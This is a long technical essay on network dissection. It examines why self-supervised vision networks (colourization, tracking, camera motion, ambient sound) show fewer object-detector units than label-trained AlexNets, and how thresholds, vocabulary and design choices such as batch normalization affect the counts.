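where $M_g$ is a matrix that the network learns for that kind of movement and applies to every scene. If the camera turns left, for example, one matrix has to predict the new representation of a street as well as that of a car park.

You can tell how a camera moved by locating the same points in both pictures and measuring how far they shifted, so neither task requires recognizing what is in the view. Strong edges and distinctive patterns are good for matching points. MIT CSAIL's published unit lists are consistent with this, since most of the detectors in both networks are for textures, though the textures differ a lot between the two.

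| Best label | "moving" detectors | "egomotion" detectors |
|---|---|---|
| lined | 11 | 0 |
| banded | 10 | 0 |
| striped | 5 | 3 |
| pleated | 3 | 0 |
| chequered | 5 | 6 |
| veined | 2 | 9 |
| meshed | 0 | 4 |
| other textures | 4 | 7 |

In the "moving" network, 29 of the 40 texture detectors respond to patterns of roughly parallel lines (lined, banded, striped or pleated). In the egomotion network, only 3 of 29 do, and veins, checks and meshes are more common.

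The tracking network learns from patches that a program has followed through a video. Its designers take a patch $x$ at the start of a track, the same patch $x^+$ at the end, and an unrelated patch $x^-$ from elsewhere. With $D$ as the distance between two representations and $m$ as a fixed margin, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; D(x, x^+) - D(x, x^-) + m\big)$$

The loss is zero once the unrelated patch is farther from the first patch than the tracked patch is, by at least the margin. A tracked cyclist may turn, shrink and move into shadow, and a network that represents the first and last patches similarly has learned to ignore such changes. But the pattern on the cyclist's shirt stays the same, and a random patch from another video seldom shares it. The network can therefore solve many of the comparisons by texture alone, and texture detectors dominate among its units. Zhou and colleagues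 suggest, as they do for colourization, that textures might be good enough for the task.

In the frame-order task, the network receives three video frames and determines whether they are in the order they were recorded. Recognizing how a person's posture changes during a movement such as a golf swing helps with this. The frames come from parts of the video with a lot of motion, because the order can't be determined when almost nothing moves.

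The object-centric network trains on regions that a separate program has selected as likely to contain an object. It learns to represent such regions similarly when they come from neighbouring frames. The training data therefore reflects an idea of what an object is, although nobody names the objects.

Transitive invariance combines two sources of similarity. For example, tracking links two views of one car, and a network trained on context prediction links that car with another of similar appearance. If view A of the first car resembles view A of the second, and tracking links each to view B of its own car, the two B views should have similar representations, even though they may share little texture. This makes texture less useful than in plain tracking, so transitive invariance should produce more object detectors. A simple comparison of the two networks can't confirm this, because the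 transitive-invariance network uses a different architecture, VGG.

### Do units represent what the task requires?

Bau and colleagues' explanation sounds right for several of these networks, but they worked out what the tasks require after seeing the units. They say textures are enough for colouring and parts are useful for jigsaws. Yet head detectors appear in both networks, and the sound network has two as well. Skin colour or the arrangement of a face could explain each case, but an explanation that can fit heads in any network doesn't predict much. Heads may simply be easy to detect. When Zhou and colleagues looked for head detectors among random mixtures of units in a Places-trained network, the pictures that most strongly activated the best mixture looked like a consistent set of heads, although its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit.

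The two camera-motion networks are harder to explain this way. Their tasks are similar and seem to require much the same knowledge, but one network has 21 detectors for lined and banded textures and the other has none. Perhaps parallel lines help a network predict a movement but not a representation. I expect most people who knew only the two tasks would have no opinion on which network would develop detectors for lines and which for veins.

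The egomotion network also has two units whose best label is "ball pit". MIT CSAIL lists one of them with an IoU of 0.09, and no other detector in the network scores higher. Working out how a camera moved can't require a concept of ball pits, so the unit probably responds to dense, blob-like patterns, which ball pit images match best in Broden. A label is the closest concept in the list, and it may have little to do with what made the unit useful.

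Label-trained networks provide a further check because their tasks are easier to describe. The Places-trained AlexNet outputs only scene categories, but people described just 21 of its 194 interpretable conv5 units as scene units. Most of the others respond to objects that help to recognize a scene, such as a bed in a bedroom.

Changing the task while keeping the network is a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, and they also did the reverse. If the current task determined the concepts, most units should change. But 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept after the switch to Places, and 135 did after the switch to ImageNet. Some of the changes support the explanation quite well. After the switch to Places, two dog units became a horse unit and a cow unit, and Places contains pastures and corrals but has no classes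 for dog breeds.

Other changes look more like reuse of what a unit already detected. For example, a unit that detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed concept when the network moved to Places, 47 kept a preference for similar shapes, 31 for similar textures and 18 for similar colours, while 13 moved to a similar type of object. The remaining 8 showed no clear pattern. So the task influences what a unit detects, but what the unit detected before also has a large influence.

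Training settings also affect which units a network develops, even when the task stays the same. Bau and colleagues retrained the Places205 network without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. The new network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, but its accuracy barely changed, from 50.0% to 49.2%. Recognizing scenes can't have required less information about objects the second time, so the task determines what information a layer has to carry but not which units carry it.

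Tests of the whole layer show how much the unit labels can leave out. Zhang and colleagues compared several pretext tasks on PASCAL, a set of photographs with labelled objects. In the first test below, the convolutional layers stayed frozen and only the later layers learned the new task. In the second, all layers could change, and the network also had to locate the objects. The scores are mean average precision in per cent.

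| Earlier training | Classifying objects, frozen layers | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 78.9 | 56.8 |
| colourization | 61.5 | about 47 |
| context prediction | 55.1 | 51.1 |
| tracking | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| learning by moving | 31.0 | 43.9 |
| none (starting weights set from the data) | 39.2 | 45.6 |

Texture detectors dominate in both the colourization and tracking networks, but the colourization network scores nine points higher on object classification. It also scores higher than the network trained on context prediction, a task chosen because it seemed to require knowledge of objects and their parts. The "moving" network scores lower than an untrained network. Counting texture detectors doesn't distinguish these networks. If colourization requires information about objects, the network's conv5 layer encodes much of it in some form other than one unit per object.

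The order is different for locating objects, where context prediction does best among the pretext tasks. That makes some sense, since the network was trained to work out where things are, but this is only one comparison between networks that also differ in other ways.

### Why colourization produced almost no colour detectors

Bau and colleagues cite the near-absence of colour detectors in the colourization network as support for their explanation. But this network's task is to predict colour, so on a simple reading of "concepts required by the task", colour should be the main one.

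The grey input explains part of the result. Changing a red apple in a photograph to green, while keeping every pixel's lightness the same, doesn't change the network's input, so no unit's activation changes either. No unit in this network can therefore respond to red itself, only to shapes and textures that usually go with it.

Even so, the conv5 layer must carry information about colour, because everything that reaches an AlexNet's output passes through it. If the network predicts that a region is probably green, the conv5 activations contain the information needed for that prediction. That information may be spread over units for grass, leaves and moss, which the later layers translate into green. Green would then be predicted at the output and recoverable from conv5 without having its own unit there.

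Network dissection would also miss many units that signal a colour. Suppose green covers 8% of all pixels and grass covers 3%, all of it green. A unit's mask covers the usual 0.5%, and every pixel of it falls on grass. Its IoU with "grass" is 0.5/3 = 0.17, and its IoU with "green" is 0.5/8 = 0.06. Both exceed the cut-off of 0.04, but only the best label counts, so this is a grass detector. The same holds whenever a mask lies inside a thing and the thing lies inside a colour, because the thing covers less area and so gets the higher score. A unit counts as a colour detector only if it responds to the colour on many different things, which a unit in a network without colour input can't easily do.

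For common colours the scoring rule is stricter still. If a mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels and a colour covers a larger share $c$, the overlap is at most $m$ and the union is at least $c$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{m}{c} = \frac{0.005}{c}$$

A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can therefore never score above 0.04, however good the unit is. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% and has a maximum score of 0.055. Only fairly rare colours can score well above 0.04. The published lists are consistent with this, since all 15 colour detectors in the two camera-motion networks are for red, yellow or purple, and no unit labelled "black" scores above 0.02.

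Having almost no colour detectors is unremarkable for a conv5 layer, judging by other networks. According to Bau and colleagues' project page, the units of the Places-trained AlexNet represent many objects and textures, some scenes, parts and materials, and "a color", in the singular. The sound network has no colour detectors, although it trained on video frames that were presumably in colour. The egomotion network has four, all for red.

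Colour units are much more common in early layers. People described 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer of the Places-trained AlexNet as colour units, but only 12 of the 194 in conv5. Network dissection gives a similar picture of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, for which MIT CSAIL lists 13 first-layer detectors, 6 of them for colours. Removing colour from the input should have a large effect in the first layer, but the tasks were compared at conv5, where there were few colour units to lose.

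The "moving" network, which outputs a camera movement, has 11 colour detectors (6 for red, 4 for yellow and 1 for purple), while the network that has to produce colours has almost none. The "moving" network receives colour as input, but colour is useful to it, if at all, for finding the same point in two views. For conv5 units, having colour in the input therefore seems to matter more than having it in the output.

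This weakens the simple form of the explanation. "Required by the task" can mean that a concept must be available in the input, that the network must compute it along the way, or that it is part of the output. A colourization network receives no colour in its input, and its whole output is colour. Along the way it needs cues to colour, which may be textures, surfaces or heads. If the explanation covers only what a network computes along the way, the missing colour detectors are not evidence against it. They are also little evidence for it, because a grey input would prevent most colour detectors under any task.

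Dissecting a network with grey input and a different objective could separate the effect of the input from that of the task. Zhang and colleagues had already fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to classify grey pictures. Linear probes on its layers were about 6 percentage points less accurate than probes on the colour version, at every depth. If this network also had almost no colour detectors, grey input would be enough to explain their absence from the colourization network.

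Two other pretext networks could also help separate the effects of input and output. The inpainting network has colour in both, so missing input could not explain a lack of colour detectors there. The split-brain network allows the comparison within a single layer, because half of its units receive only lightness and help predict colour, while the other half does the reverse. If the output determined which concepts get a unit, the colour detectors should be in the half that receives lightness. The camera-motion results suggest they would be in the half that receives colour.

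## Networks trained to match images with sound

In most of the eleven visual tasks, the target comes from the same picture or from other frames of the same video, so a network can do fairly well by matching textures. The twelfth network in the comparison, from *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2016), was instead trained to predict from a single video frame what kind of sound was playing at that moment. An extended version of the paper, *Learning Sight from Sound* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2017), adds more tests of what the network learned.

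### How a soundtrack becomes a label

A picture of a crowd suggests that people are talking, but not what they are saying at that moment. Owens and colleagues therefore used a summary of 3.75 seconds of sound instead of the exact sound. To compute it, a program splits the recording into 32 frequency bands, roughly as the inner ear does, tracks the loudness of each band over time, and describes the 32 loudness curves with 502 numbers.

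| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| average loudness of each band, and how much it varies | 64 |
| how strongly each band fluctuates at each of ten speeds | 320 |
| correlations between bands one, two, three or five steps apart | 117 |
| overall loudness | 1 |

The summary omits the timing of individual sounds but keeps their general character. Breaking waves, for example, sound much like white noise, so their frequency bands are less correlated than those of speech.

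The next step groups the summaries by k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with 30 centres, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. If $v_j$ is the summary for frame $j$ and $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $k$, the frame's label is

$$c_j = \arg\min_{k \in \{1,\dots,30\}} \lVert v_j - \mu_k \rVert$$

The network then learns to predict $c_j$ from the frame alone, as an ordinary classifier with 30 classes. Owens and colleagues left out about half of the frames, those whose sound was farther from its centre than the median distance.

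The frames in a group often have visible things in common, even though nobody names the groups and the clustering program receives no pictures. One group contains quiet indoor scenes with children, another has many people speaking at once, and another has water, usually with loud wind.

The training data came from 360,000 Flickr videos, mostly personal recordings. Ten random frames from each gave 1.8 million training frames. The network closely resembled AlexNet and had 256 units in conv5, so its units are easy to compare with those of the other networks.

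On new videos, the network chose the right group 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random guessing and 6.6% for always choosing the most common group. The low accuracy is understandable because the sound labels, which need no human annotation, are very noisy. The source of a sound is often out of the frame, dogs don't bark all the time, and some people add music to their videos.

### What people saw in the units

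Owens and colleagues studied the conv5 units before network dissection existed. They took 200,000 frames from their test videos and found the 60 that activated each unit most strongly. They then blanked out the regions of each frame where the unit's activation was below half of its maximum.

Three paid workers per unit then said whether many of the regions showed the same object and, if so, named it and marked the images that contained it. They could not answer with a texture. A unit counted as object-selective if at least 36 of its 60 images (60%) showed the object. One of the researchers then chose a standard object name for the unit.

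The sound network had 91 object-selective units out of 256. Many responded to people, with separate units for adults, babies and crowds, and others responded to things such as waterfalls. An AlexNet trained on Places scene labels had 117 object-selective units. Owens and colleagues also tested two networks trained on visual pretext tasks. The tracking network had 72 object-selective units, often for "stuff" such as grass, ground and water. The network that learned from camera movement had 27, which responded to similar things. Owens and colleagues call this the egomotion network, and Bau and colleagues list it as "moving".

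They also looked at the context-prediction network, without giving a count. Many of its units responded to a position in the picture instead of an object, including one that responded most strongly to the upper-left corner. Such a unit would help the network work out where a patch belongs, perhaps through the colour fringes that camera lenses leave.

The 60% rule is a convention, like the IoU cut-off. It allows 24 of a unit's 60 images to show something else, and a stricter rule can only lower the counts. Owens and colleagues plotted each network's count against the threshold, but they discuss only the counts at 60%.

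The number of units counted in each network depended heavily on the test images. The first count used frames from the same video collection as the sound network's training data, which gave that network an advantage. When Owens and colleagues repeated the procedure on 200,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from the scene collection SUN, the sound network's count fell from 91 to 67 and the tracking network's from 72 to 61, which narrowed the gap from 19 units to 6. Most of the tracking network's units still responded to grass, plants and similar stuff, so the difference in what the units detected persisted more than the difference in their number.

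The two visual networks had another disadvantage because they had trained on much smaller crops than this test used. Some of their units may have responded differently at the new scale.

### Why dissection finds far fewer object units

Network dissection also found units for people and cars in the sound network. In their talk, Zhou and colleagues show a head unit with an IoU of 0.061, a car unit with 0.063 and a creek unit with 0.031, below the cut-off. MIT CSAIL lists other units just below the cut-off, at 0.03, including a waterfall unit, a person unit and a second car unit. Both methods therefore found units that respond to people and flowing water, but several of these units score too low to count under dissection.

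The totals are very different.

| Network | Object-selective by human naming | Object detectors by dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Places labels | 117 | 81 |
| sound | 91 | 7 |
| moving | 27 | 9 |

Some of the gap comes from which activations each method uses. People name a unit from its 60 strongest images, which are 0.03% of the pool of 200,000, while dissection uses the top 0.5% of all grid cells, a share about 17 times as large. A unit can respond to babies in its 60 strongest images and to many other things in images ranked slightly lower. People would name it a baby unit, but its dissection mask would cover the other things too.

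IoU also lowers a unit's score for every part of the object that the unit misses, which human naming doesn't. If a share $p$ of a unit's mask falls on a concept that covers a share $c$ of the pixels, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{0.005\,p}{0.005 + c - 0.005\,p}$$

When 60% of the mask is on target, the score is 0.14 if the object covers 2% of the pixels. If the object covers 10%, the score is only 0.03 and the unit fails. The cutoff is about 7%. This makes it hard for a unit to pass as a detector of something very common, and harder still if the unit responds to only one kind of that thing. For example, a unit that detects babies would miss every adult when scored against the label "person".

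Labels also account for some of the difference. The workers could choose only objects, so a unit that responds to the surface of water could count as a water unit, while in dissection it might match a texture better and count as a texture detector. Broden also treats heads as parts, whereas a person shown a set of faces may well write "person". This affects few units, because only three of the sound network's detectors are for parts.

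But these differences should lower the count for every network, and dissection finds 92% fewer object units than human naming in the sound network, compared with only 31% fewer in the Places-trained AlexNets. The two Places counts come from networks trained on different versions of the data, with 205 classes for the human count and 365 for dissection, but this seems unlikely to explain much. The sound network's units must differ in some other way, most likely because they are selective at their peak activation and much less so below it. A noisy training target could produce this pattern, and batch normalization, which the sound network used, may also have contributed.

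Human naming and dissection also rank the networks differently. By human naming, the sound network has more than three times as many object units as the "moving" network, but by dissection "moving" has slightly more. Owens and colleagues write that dissection reached a similar conclusion to theirs. Both methods did find object units in the sound network, but their counts were not similar.

In a third test, the sound network did better than "moving". Owens and colleagues kept only the peak activation of each conv5 unit in a picture, which gives 256 numbers, and trained a linear classifier on them to recognize the objects in PASCAL photographs. This test depends on the choice of units, unlike a linear probe on the whole layer, because mixing the units changes their peaks.

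| Network | Peak of each unit | Layer with its layout |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| Places labels | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| colourization | 38.8 | 48.3 |
| sound (30 groups) | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| tracking | 33.5 | 42.2 |
| context prediction | 27.7 | 46.7 |
| moving | 22.7 | 31.1 |

The scores are mean average precision in per cent. The sound and context-prediction networks score nearly the same when the classifier gets the layout of the activations, but the sound network scores nine points higher when the classifier gets only the peaks. This is consistent with the context-prediction network having position units. The colourization network scores slightly higher than the sound network on both measures, though most of its detectors are for textures, so a network can score well on peaks without having many units that people would name after objects.

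Neither counting method shows that a unit is a reliable detector by everyday standards. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units classed as object detectors by dissection in label-trained networks, and found that they had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates as classifiers. The human rule is more lenient in this respect because it doesn't check how many pictures of the object leave the unit inactive.

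### Judging whether a frame and a sound belong together

*Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017) replaced the hand-designed sound summary with a second network that learns its own description of the sound. In the training task, called audio-visual correspondence, the networks receive one video frame and one second of sound, and classify the pair as coming from the same moment of one video or from two different videos.

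One subnetwork processes the frame and another processes a spectrogram, a plot of the sound's frequencies over time. Each subnetwork ends in 512 units, and each unit takes the maximum activation of one channel over all positions. A small third network takes these 1,024 numbers and predicts whether the frame and sound match. All three start from random weights and train together. Training on Flickr videos used 60 million pairs of frames and sounds.

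The networks judged 78% of the Flickr pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. In informal tests, people did only a few percentage points better. On a smaller set of videos of human actions, the networks' accuracy was 74%. Arandjelović and Zisserman also trained the two subnetworks on the action labels, froze them, and trained only the final part to match images with sound. That version also scored 74%, so features trained on labels gave no advantage here.

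To find out what each visual unit responds to, the researchers looked at the five test frames, without sound, that activated it most. After training on the action videos, some units responded to guitars, accordions, keyboards, clarinets, bowling alleys and lawnmowers, with different units for acoustic and bass guitars. Heat maps showed where in the frame a unit was active. The clarinet unit was active mostly where the instrument meets the player's face, so its heat map would probably outline a clarinet badly.

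The Flickr-trained network had units for water, crowds, railways, sky and written text, among other things. The sky unit didn't respond to water, so it was not simply a detector of blue. The network had separate units for the surface of water and for underwater scenes.

Among 512 units, some will have top images that agree by chance. Arandjelović and Zisserman therefore repeated the search on an untrained network, using the action videos, which have 34 labelled classes. They counted the classes for which at least one unit had four or more of its top five frames from that class, then lowered the threshold to three.

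| Visual network | Classes with a unit at 4 of 5 | Classes with a unit at 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| trained on correspondence | 10 | 23 |
| untrained | 1 | 4 |

One can also work out what pure chance would give. If each unit's top five frames were random draws from 34 equally common classes, the probability that at least three belong to one class would be

$$\frac{10 \cdot 33^2 + 5 \cdot 33 + 1}{34^4} \approx 0.0083$$

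About four of the 512 units would pass by chance, which matches the untrained network's result. At a threshold of four out of five frames, chance would give 0.06 units. The trained network has far more passing units than either figure, so training produced the preference for these classes. The evidence for any single unit is still thin, because five frames are too few to show how it responds to the rest of the data.

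The networks never received the action labels, but people had labelled the videos, and Arandjelović and Zisserman had selected 34 classes of action that one can both see and hear. Fifteen of these classes involve playing a named instrument, so the instrument units depend partly on human choices about what went into the training set. The units for the Flickr videos are better evidence in this respect, although the researchers who studied those units named them themselves and did not count them.

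### Does sound single out objects?

Owens and colleagues attribute the object units to the fact that many visual changes in a scene barely affect its sound. A beach sounds much the same at noon and at dusk, from different angles, and with or without people in the shot. A network that has to give all those frames the same label must detect the water, or something that goes with it such as sand, and ignore the lighting and camera angle. In *Objects that Sound*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2018) add that sights and sounds occur together because they have a common cause, such as a musician plucking a string.

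The best test of the explanation is a control experiment in which Owens and colleagues kept the clustering method and the network but replaced each sound summary with a histogram of 512 small visual patterns describing the frame's texture. The frames in each group still looked alike and often shared objects, but few of the resulting units were selective for objects. Most responded to regions without a definite shape, such as grass and water. On PASCAL, a classifier using the layer with its spatial layout preserved scored 37.5, compared with 45.8 for the network trained with sound.

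Neither training on video frames nor sorting single pictures into groups is therefore enough to produce many object units; the difference came from the training target. Owens and colleagues suggest that the control network learned to approximate the texture summary directly, which it could do without recognizing anything.

The experiment doesn't show that insensitivity to lighting and viewpoint is what matters. The tracking network also has to ignore changes in lighting and viewpoint, yet its units mostly detect stuff. Its two patches usually have the same texture, however, so it can match them by texture, which is impossible with a frame and a sound. A better explanation may be that sound removes this shortcut. Textures can still be useful cues, since the look of open water is a good clue to the sound of waves, and three quarters of the sound network's dissected detectors are for textures.

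The other half of the explanation is that a network can learn from sound only about things that go with a sound. One of the researchers marked which of the detected objects have a characteristic sound in the videos. The counts below are split by whether the object has such a sound.

| Network | Units for objects with a characteristic sound | Units for other objects |
|---|---|---|
| sound | 49 | 42 |
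| Places labels | 26 | 91 |

The sound network has nearly twice as many units for noisy objects and fewer than half as many for the rest. Its lower total is therefore entirely due to objects without a sound of their own. But it still has 42 units for those objects, so an object can get a unit by occurring with a sound it doesn't make. Fireworks are counted among the objects without their own sound because the videos usually recorded wind or speech with them instead of bangs. Arandjelović and Zisserman explain their text unit similarly, by noting that written text often means somebody is narrating.

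The researchers also listened to the clips behind each unit's 30 strongest frames. When a frame showed an object with a characteristic sound, that sound was audible 81.2% of the time for the sound network and 75.9% for the Places network. The similar rates suggest that sight and sound were linked in the videos used to test both networks, and that only one of the networks had learned from that link.

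Training with sound seems to help most with recognizing people. Owens and colleagues used only the 30 group probabilities predicted by a version of the network to recognize PASCAL objects. The average score was 14.7%, but people scored 75%, close to the 78% achieved with the whole last layer of the context-prediction network. People are also the most common object in PASCAL, which raises the score that even a poor classifier gets, but some advantage is expected because several of the sound groups contain speech.

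The units a network develops depend on the videos it is trained on. When Owens and colleagues trained the same kind of network on AudioSet, a collection with many music videos, it again had many units for faces, but also many for musical instruments. They also trained a network on AudioSet's human labels for 527 kinds of sound. This network scored 55.6 on PASCAL, compared with 48.8 for the best network trained on unlabelled sound from the same collection and 65.6 for one trained on ImageNet labels. The people who labelled the sounds had watched the videos, so their labels may contain visual information. Owens and colleagues did not report how many object units the network trained on these labels had, which would have helped show whether the noise in the sound groups limits the number of such units.

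## What else differed between the networks, and what the score misses

Different research groups built the networks in the 2017 and 2018 comparison, and each group chose its own pictures, network design and training schedule. Bau and colleagues call the pretext networks comparable to each other because all ten use AlexNet or a network derived from it. But the networks also differed in many ways besides the training objective, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap between networks trained with and without labels. The table compares three pretext networks with the AlexNet trained on Places205.

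| | Places205 labels | context | colourization | sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 2.4 million scene photographs | 1.3 million ImageNet pictures | the same 1.3 million | 1.8 million frames, mostly from personal videos |
| Input | whole picture | two patches of 96 by 96 pixels | whole picture | whole frame |
| Colour in the input | yes | partly removed | none | yes |
| Changes to AlexNet | none | two copies with shared weights, joined late; batch normalization | final layers predict colours | batch normalization |
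| Length of training | 300,000 iterations | about four weeks on one graphics processor | 450,000 iterations | 320,000 iterations |

### Pictures, patches and training time

The context and colourization networks trained on the same pictures as the ImageNet-labelled AlexNet, so the choice of pictures can't explain why they have fewer object detectors. It could explain the shortage in the networks trained on video. The two camera-motion networks learned from driving footage, which repeatedly shows roads, cars, trees and sky, so training on it is unlikely to produce units for beds or lamps. The three pretext networks with exact published counts (sound, "moving" and "egomotion") were all trained on video, so we can't tell how much of their shortage of object detectors comes from the objective and how much from the pictures.

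One experiment gives a rough idea of how much the training pictures matter when the task stays the same. Doersch and colleagues trained their context network on ImageNet and also on a Yahoo collection of Flickr photographs, then adapted both versions to locating objects in PASCAL. The ImageNet version scored 45.7% or 46.3%, depending on how they removed colour, and the Yahoo version scored 44.2%. A network without pretext training scored 39.8%. Most of the benefit of pretext training therefore remained when the pictures changed, but these scores measure how useful the features are, not how many units match a concept.

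Training on patches creates a problem of scale that the labelled AlexNets don't have. Doersch and colleagues resized each ImageNet picture to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels before cutting patches from it. AlexNet's usual input is 227 by 227 pixels, or about 51,500, so when a whole picture is shrunk to that size, everything in it is 1.7 to 3 times smaller in each direction than it was during training. A unit that learned to respond to a dog's face at the training scale might not respond to the much smaller face in a Broden picture.

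Removing colour seems to do less harm, at least to the features as a whole. *Colorization as a Proxy Task for Visual Understanding* (2017) reports that putting colour back into the input of a colourization-trained network brought no benefit on later tasks. It also reports that the loss, architecture and training details all mattered for getting competitive results. This is a problem for any comparison with one network per task, because a different colourization network might have had a different number of detectors.

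Training time is a weaker objection. The sound network processed 256 frames per iteration, or about 82 million in total, slightly more than the 77 million pictures that the Places205 network processed. Object detectors began to appear in the Places205 network after 10,000 iterations. If they formed at a similar rate in the sound network, it had ample time to develop them.

### Small changes to AlexNet

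Several experiments on label-trained networks show that the number of detectors can change a lot while the task and the accuracy stay almost the same. In one, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 units to 768, and averaged each unit's activation over the picture before the final classification. After training on Places365, this network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had many more unique detectors. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

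Dropout is another example. Training the Places205 network without it shifted the balance from objects to textures, and the pretext networks differ from the labelled ones in the same way. AlexNet applies dropout in its fully connected layers, which many pretext designs replace or rearrange. Some of the pretext networks may therefore have trained without dropout, which could account for some of their surplus of textures.

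The clearest case is batch normalization, a technique that makes training faster and more stable. During training it rescales each unit's activation $a_k$ using the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that unit over the current batch of pictures:

$$a_k' = \gamma_k\,\frac{a_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k$$

Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, in which the network learns a scale $\gamma_k$ and a shift $\beta_k$, to every convolutional layer of the Places205 AlexNet and retrained it on the same pictures and labels. Accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% for the original, but the number of detectors fell sharply.

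The rescaling alone can't have caused this, because multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the same locations in its top 0.5%. The network must have learned different weights. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training and spread a concept over several units. They didn't test this intuition. They also use "whitens" loosely, since full whitening would remove the correlations between units, and the formula above only gives them a common scale.

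Owens and colleagues used batch normalization in the sound network, and Zhang and colleagues used it in the deeper of their colourization networks. The context network also used it, because training otherwise got stuck giving all eight positions the same probability, but its version omitted $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$. The standard AlexNet that served as the labelled baseline has no batch normalization. This confound therefore works against the pretext networks, and the sound network's count probably understates what its task can produce.

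It is hard to say how much batch normalization lowered the sound network's count, because the papers show the drop for the Places205 network only as a bar in a chart. As an extreme case, suppose it did as much damage as a random rotation of the layer, which removed 80% of the unique detectors. Without it, the sound network would detect 25 different objects instead of 5, more than the 21 that the ImageNet-trained AlexNet detects. The true correction is probably smaller, since ResNet uses batch normalization throughout and still has hundreds of object detectors. Batch normalization also can't explain why sound produced object units when texture summaries rarely did, because Owens and colleagues used the same kind of network for both. Still, this one untested design choice could account for anything from a little to nearly all of the sound network's deficit, so I would not use its count of seven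 to rank sound against human labels.

### What the vocabulary rewards

All of these networks were scored the same way, but the scores may be biased toward some of them. Broden takes its 584 object concepts from ADE, a collection of fully outlined scenes, and from Pascal-Context, which adds outlines to PASCAL photographs. People chose the concept names to describe rooms, streets and landscapes, or the contents of photographs taken to show common objects. A Places-trained network develops units for things that help to recognize a scene, and an ImageNet-trained network develops units for things in object photographs, so the concepts for both networks' units have a good chance of being on Broden's list.

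Pretext networks may need distinctions that Broden doesn't label. For example, the context network has a unit for the upper-left corner of a picture, which is not a Broden concept. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit could detect "the corner of a room" without getting credit. They also mention a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would have a low IoU with "chair" because it misses the rest of the chair. It is unknown how many such units the pretext networks have, so the score could be missing a handful of detectors or dozens.

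The labels also make it easier for a unit to count as a texture detector than as an object detector. A texture label covers a whole picture, so a unit for stripes gets credit for any activation in a striped picture and doesn't have to outline anything. Its score is computed only on pictures with texture labels, which make up at most about 6,600 of Broden's 63,305 pictures (47 textures with an average of 140 pictures each).

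Suppose a unit's mask covers 10% of the area of the 140 striped pictures and 0.2% of the other 6,440 texture pictures. The overlap then has the area of 14 whole pictures and the union has the area of 140 + 13 = 153, so the IoU is 0.09 and the unit passes easily. But a mask that covers 0.5% of all of Broden has the area of about 317 pictures, and only 27 pictures' worth of that is in the texture set. The rest, more than 90% of the mask, lies in street scenes, rooms and other pictures without texture labels, so what the unit responds to there doesn't affect its texture score.

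The scoring is much stricter for object units than for texture units, because most of Broden's pictures have object labels and every stray activation in them enlarges the union, which lowers the score. This applies to every network, so it doesn't cause the difference between them. But a result of "many texture detectors and few object detectors" partly reflects the scoring, since a unit that moderately prefers both a texture and an object will often count as a texture detector.

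### Thresholds and layers

Large, common concepts are at a disadvantage too, because a unit's mask is always small. To pass, a unit needs 12% of its mask on a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, but 81% on one that covers 10%. Even if its whole mask falls on the larger concept, it scores only 0.05. These figures assume that the unit is active at its average rate of 0.5% in the scored pictures. If it is twice as active there, its best possible score doubles.

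This probably disadvantages the pretext networks more than the labelled ones, because most of their known object units respond to stretches of landscape, while labelled networks have many units for compact things such as dogs or lamps.

Zhou and colleagues respond to worries about thresholds by saying that the ranking of the networks holds at different IoU cut-offs. That answers the charge that somebody picked 0.04 to get the result, and the near-misses in the three pretext networks also support this answer. But changing the cut-off leaves the scores themselves unchanged. If Broden's vocabulary or the scale of the pictures lowers those scores for pretext networks, it lowers them at every cut-off. Changing the cut-off also doesn't control for differences in batch normalization.

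The reply also concerns only one of the two thresholds. Zhou and colleagues tested the other, the 0.5% of locations at which a unit counts as active, by varying it from 0.25% to 4% on the Places205 AlexNet. Smaller values yielded fewer objects, and larger ones gave more units generic labels such as colours and textures. For instance, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose enough threshold the best label for both was the colour brown. This supports 0.5% as a sensible choice for a network trained on labels. A stricter value might work better for the sound network, whose units seem to be selective mainly at their peak, but the published tests don't check this.

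Finally, the comparison used only the last convolutional layer, a choice based on networks trained with labels. Their later layers come progressively closer to the output categories. A pretext network must output something else, such as a position or a movement, so its most object-like layer might be earlier.

Owens and colleagues' tests on PASCAL give some evidence for this. They trained classifiers on successive layers after conv5, and the ImageNet network's score rose from 65.6 to 69.6 and then 73.6. For a network trained to predict how objects move, which was not one of the twelve, the score fell from 40.8 to 31.5 and then 23.6. The scores for tracking and sound stayed roughly level, and the score for colourization rose slightly. If usefulness for recognizing objects can fall that quickly after conv5, it may start falling before conv5 in some networks. Checking this would require scoring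 the earlier layers.

### Whether the units deserve the name

These objections all concern whether the comparison is fair. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues question what the comparison counts. Using about 720,000 photographs that an ImageNet-trained AlexNet had classified correctly, they checked how well single units separated one class from the rest.

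Their best-known example is a unit in the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so anyone looking at those pictures would call it a butterfly unit. But the set contained 1,241 Monarch butterflies. The other 1,182 activated the unit less, and 72 of those didn't activate it at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more butterflies, along with far more pictures of other things.

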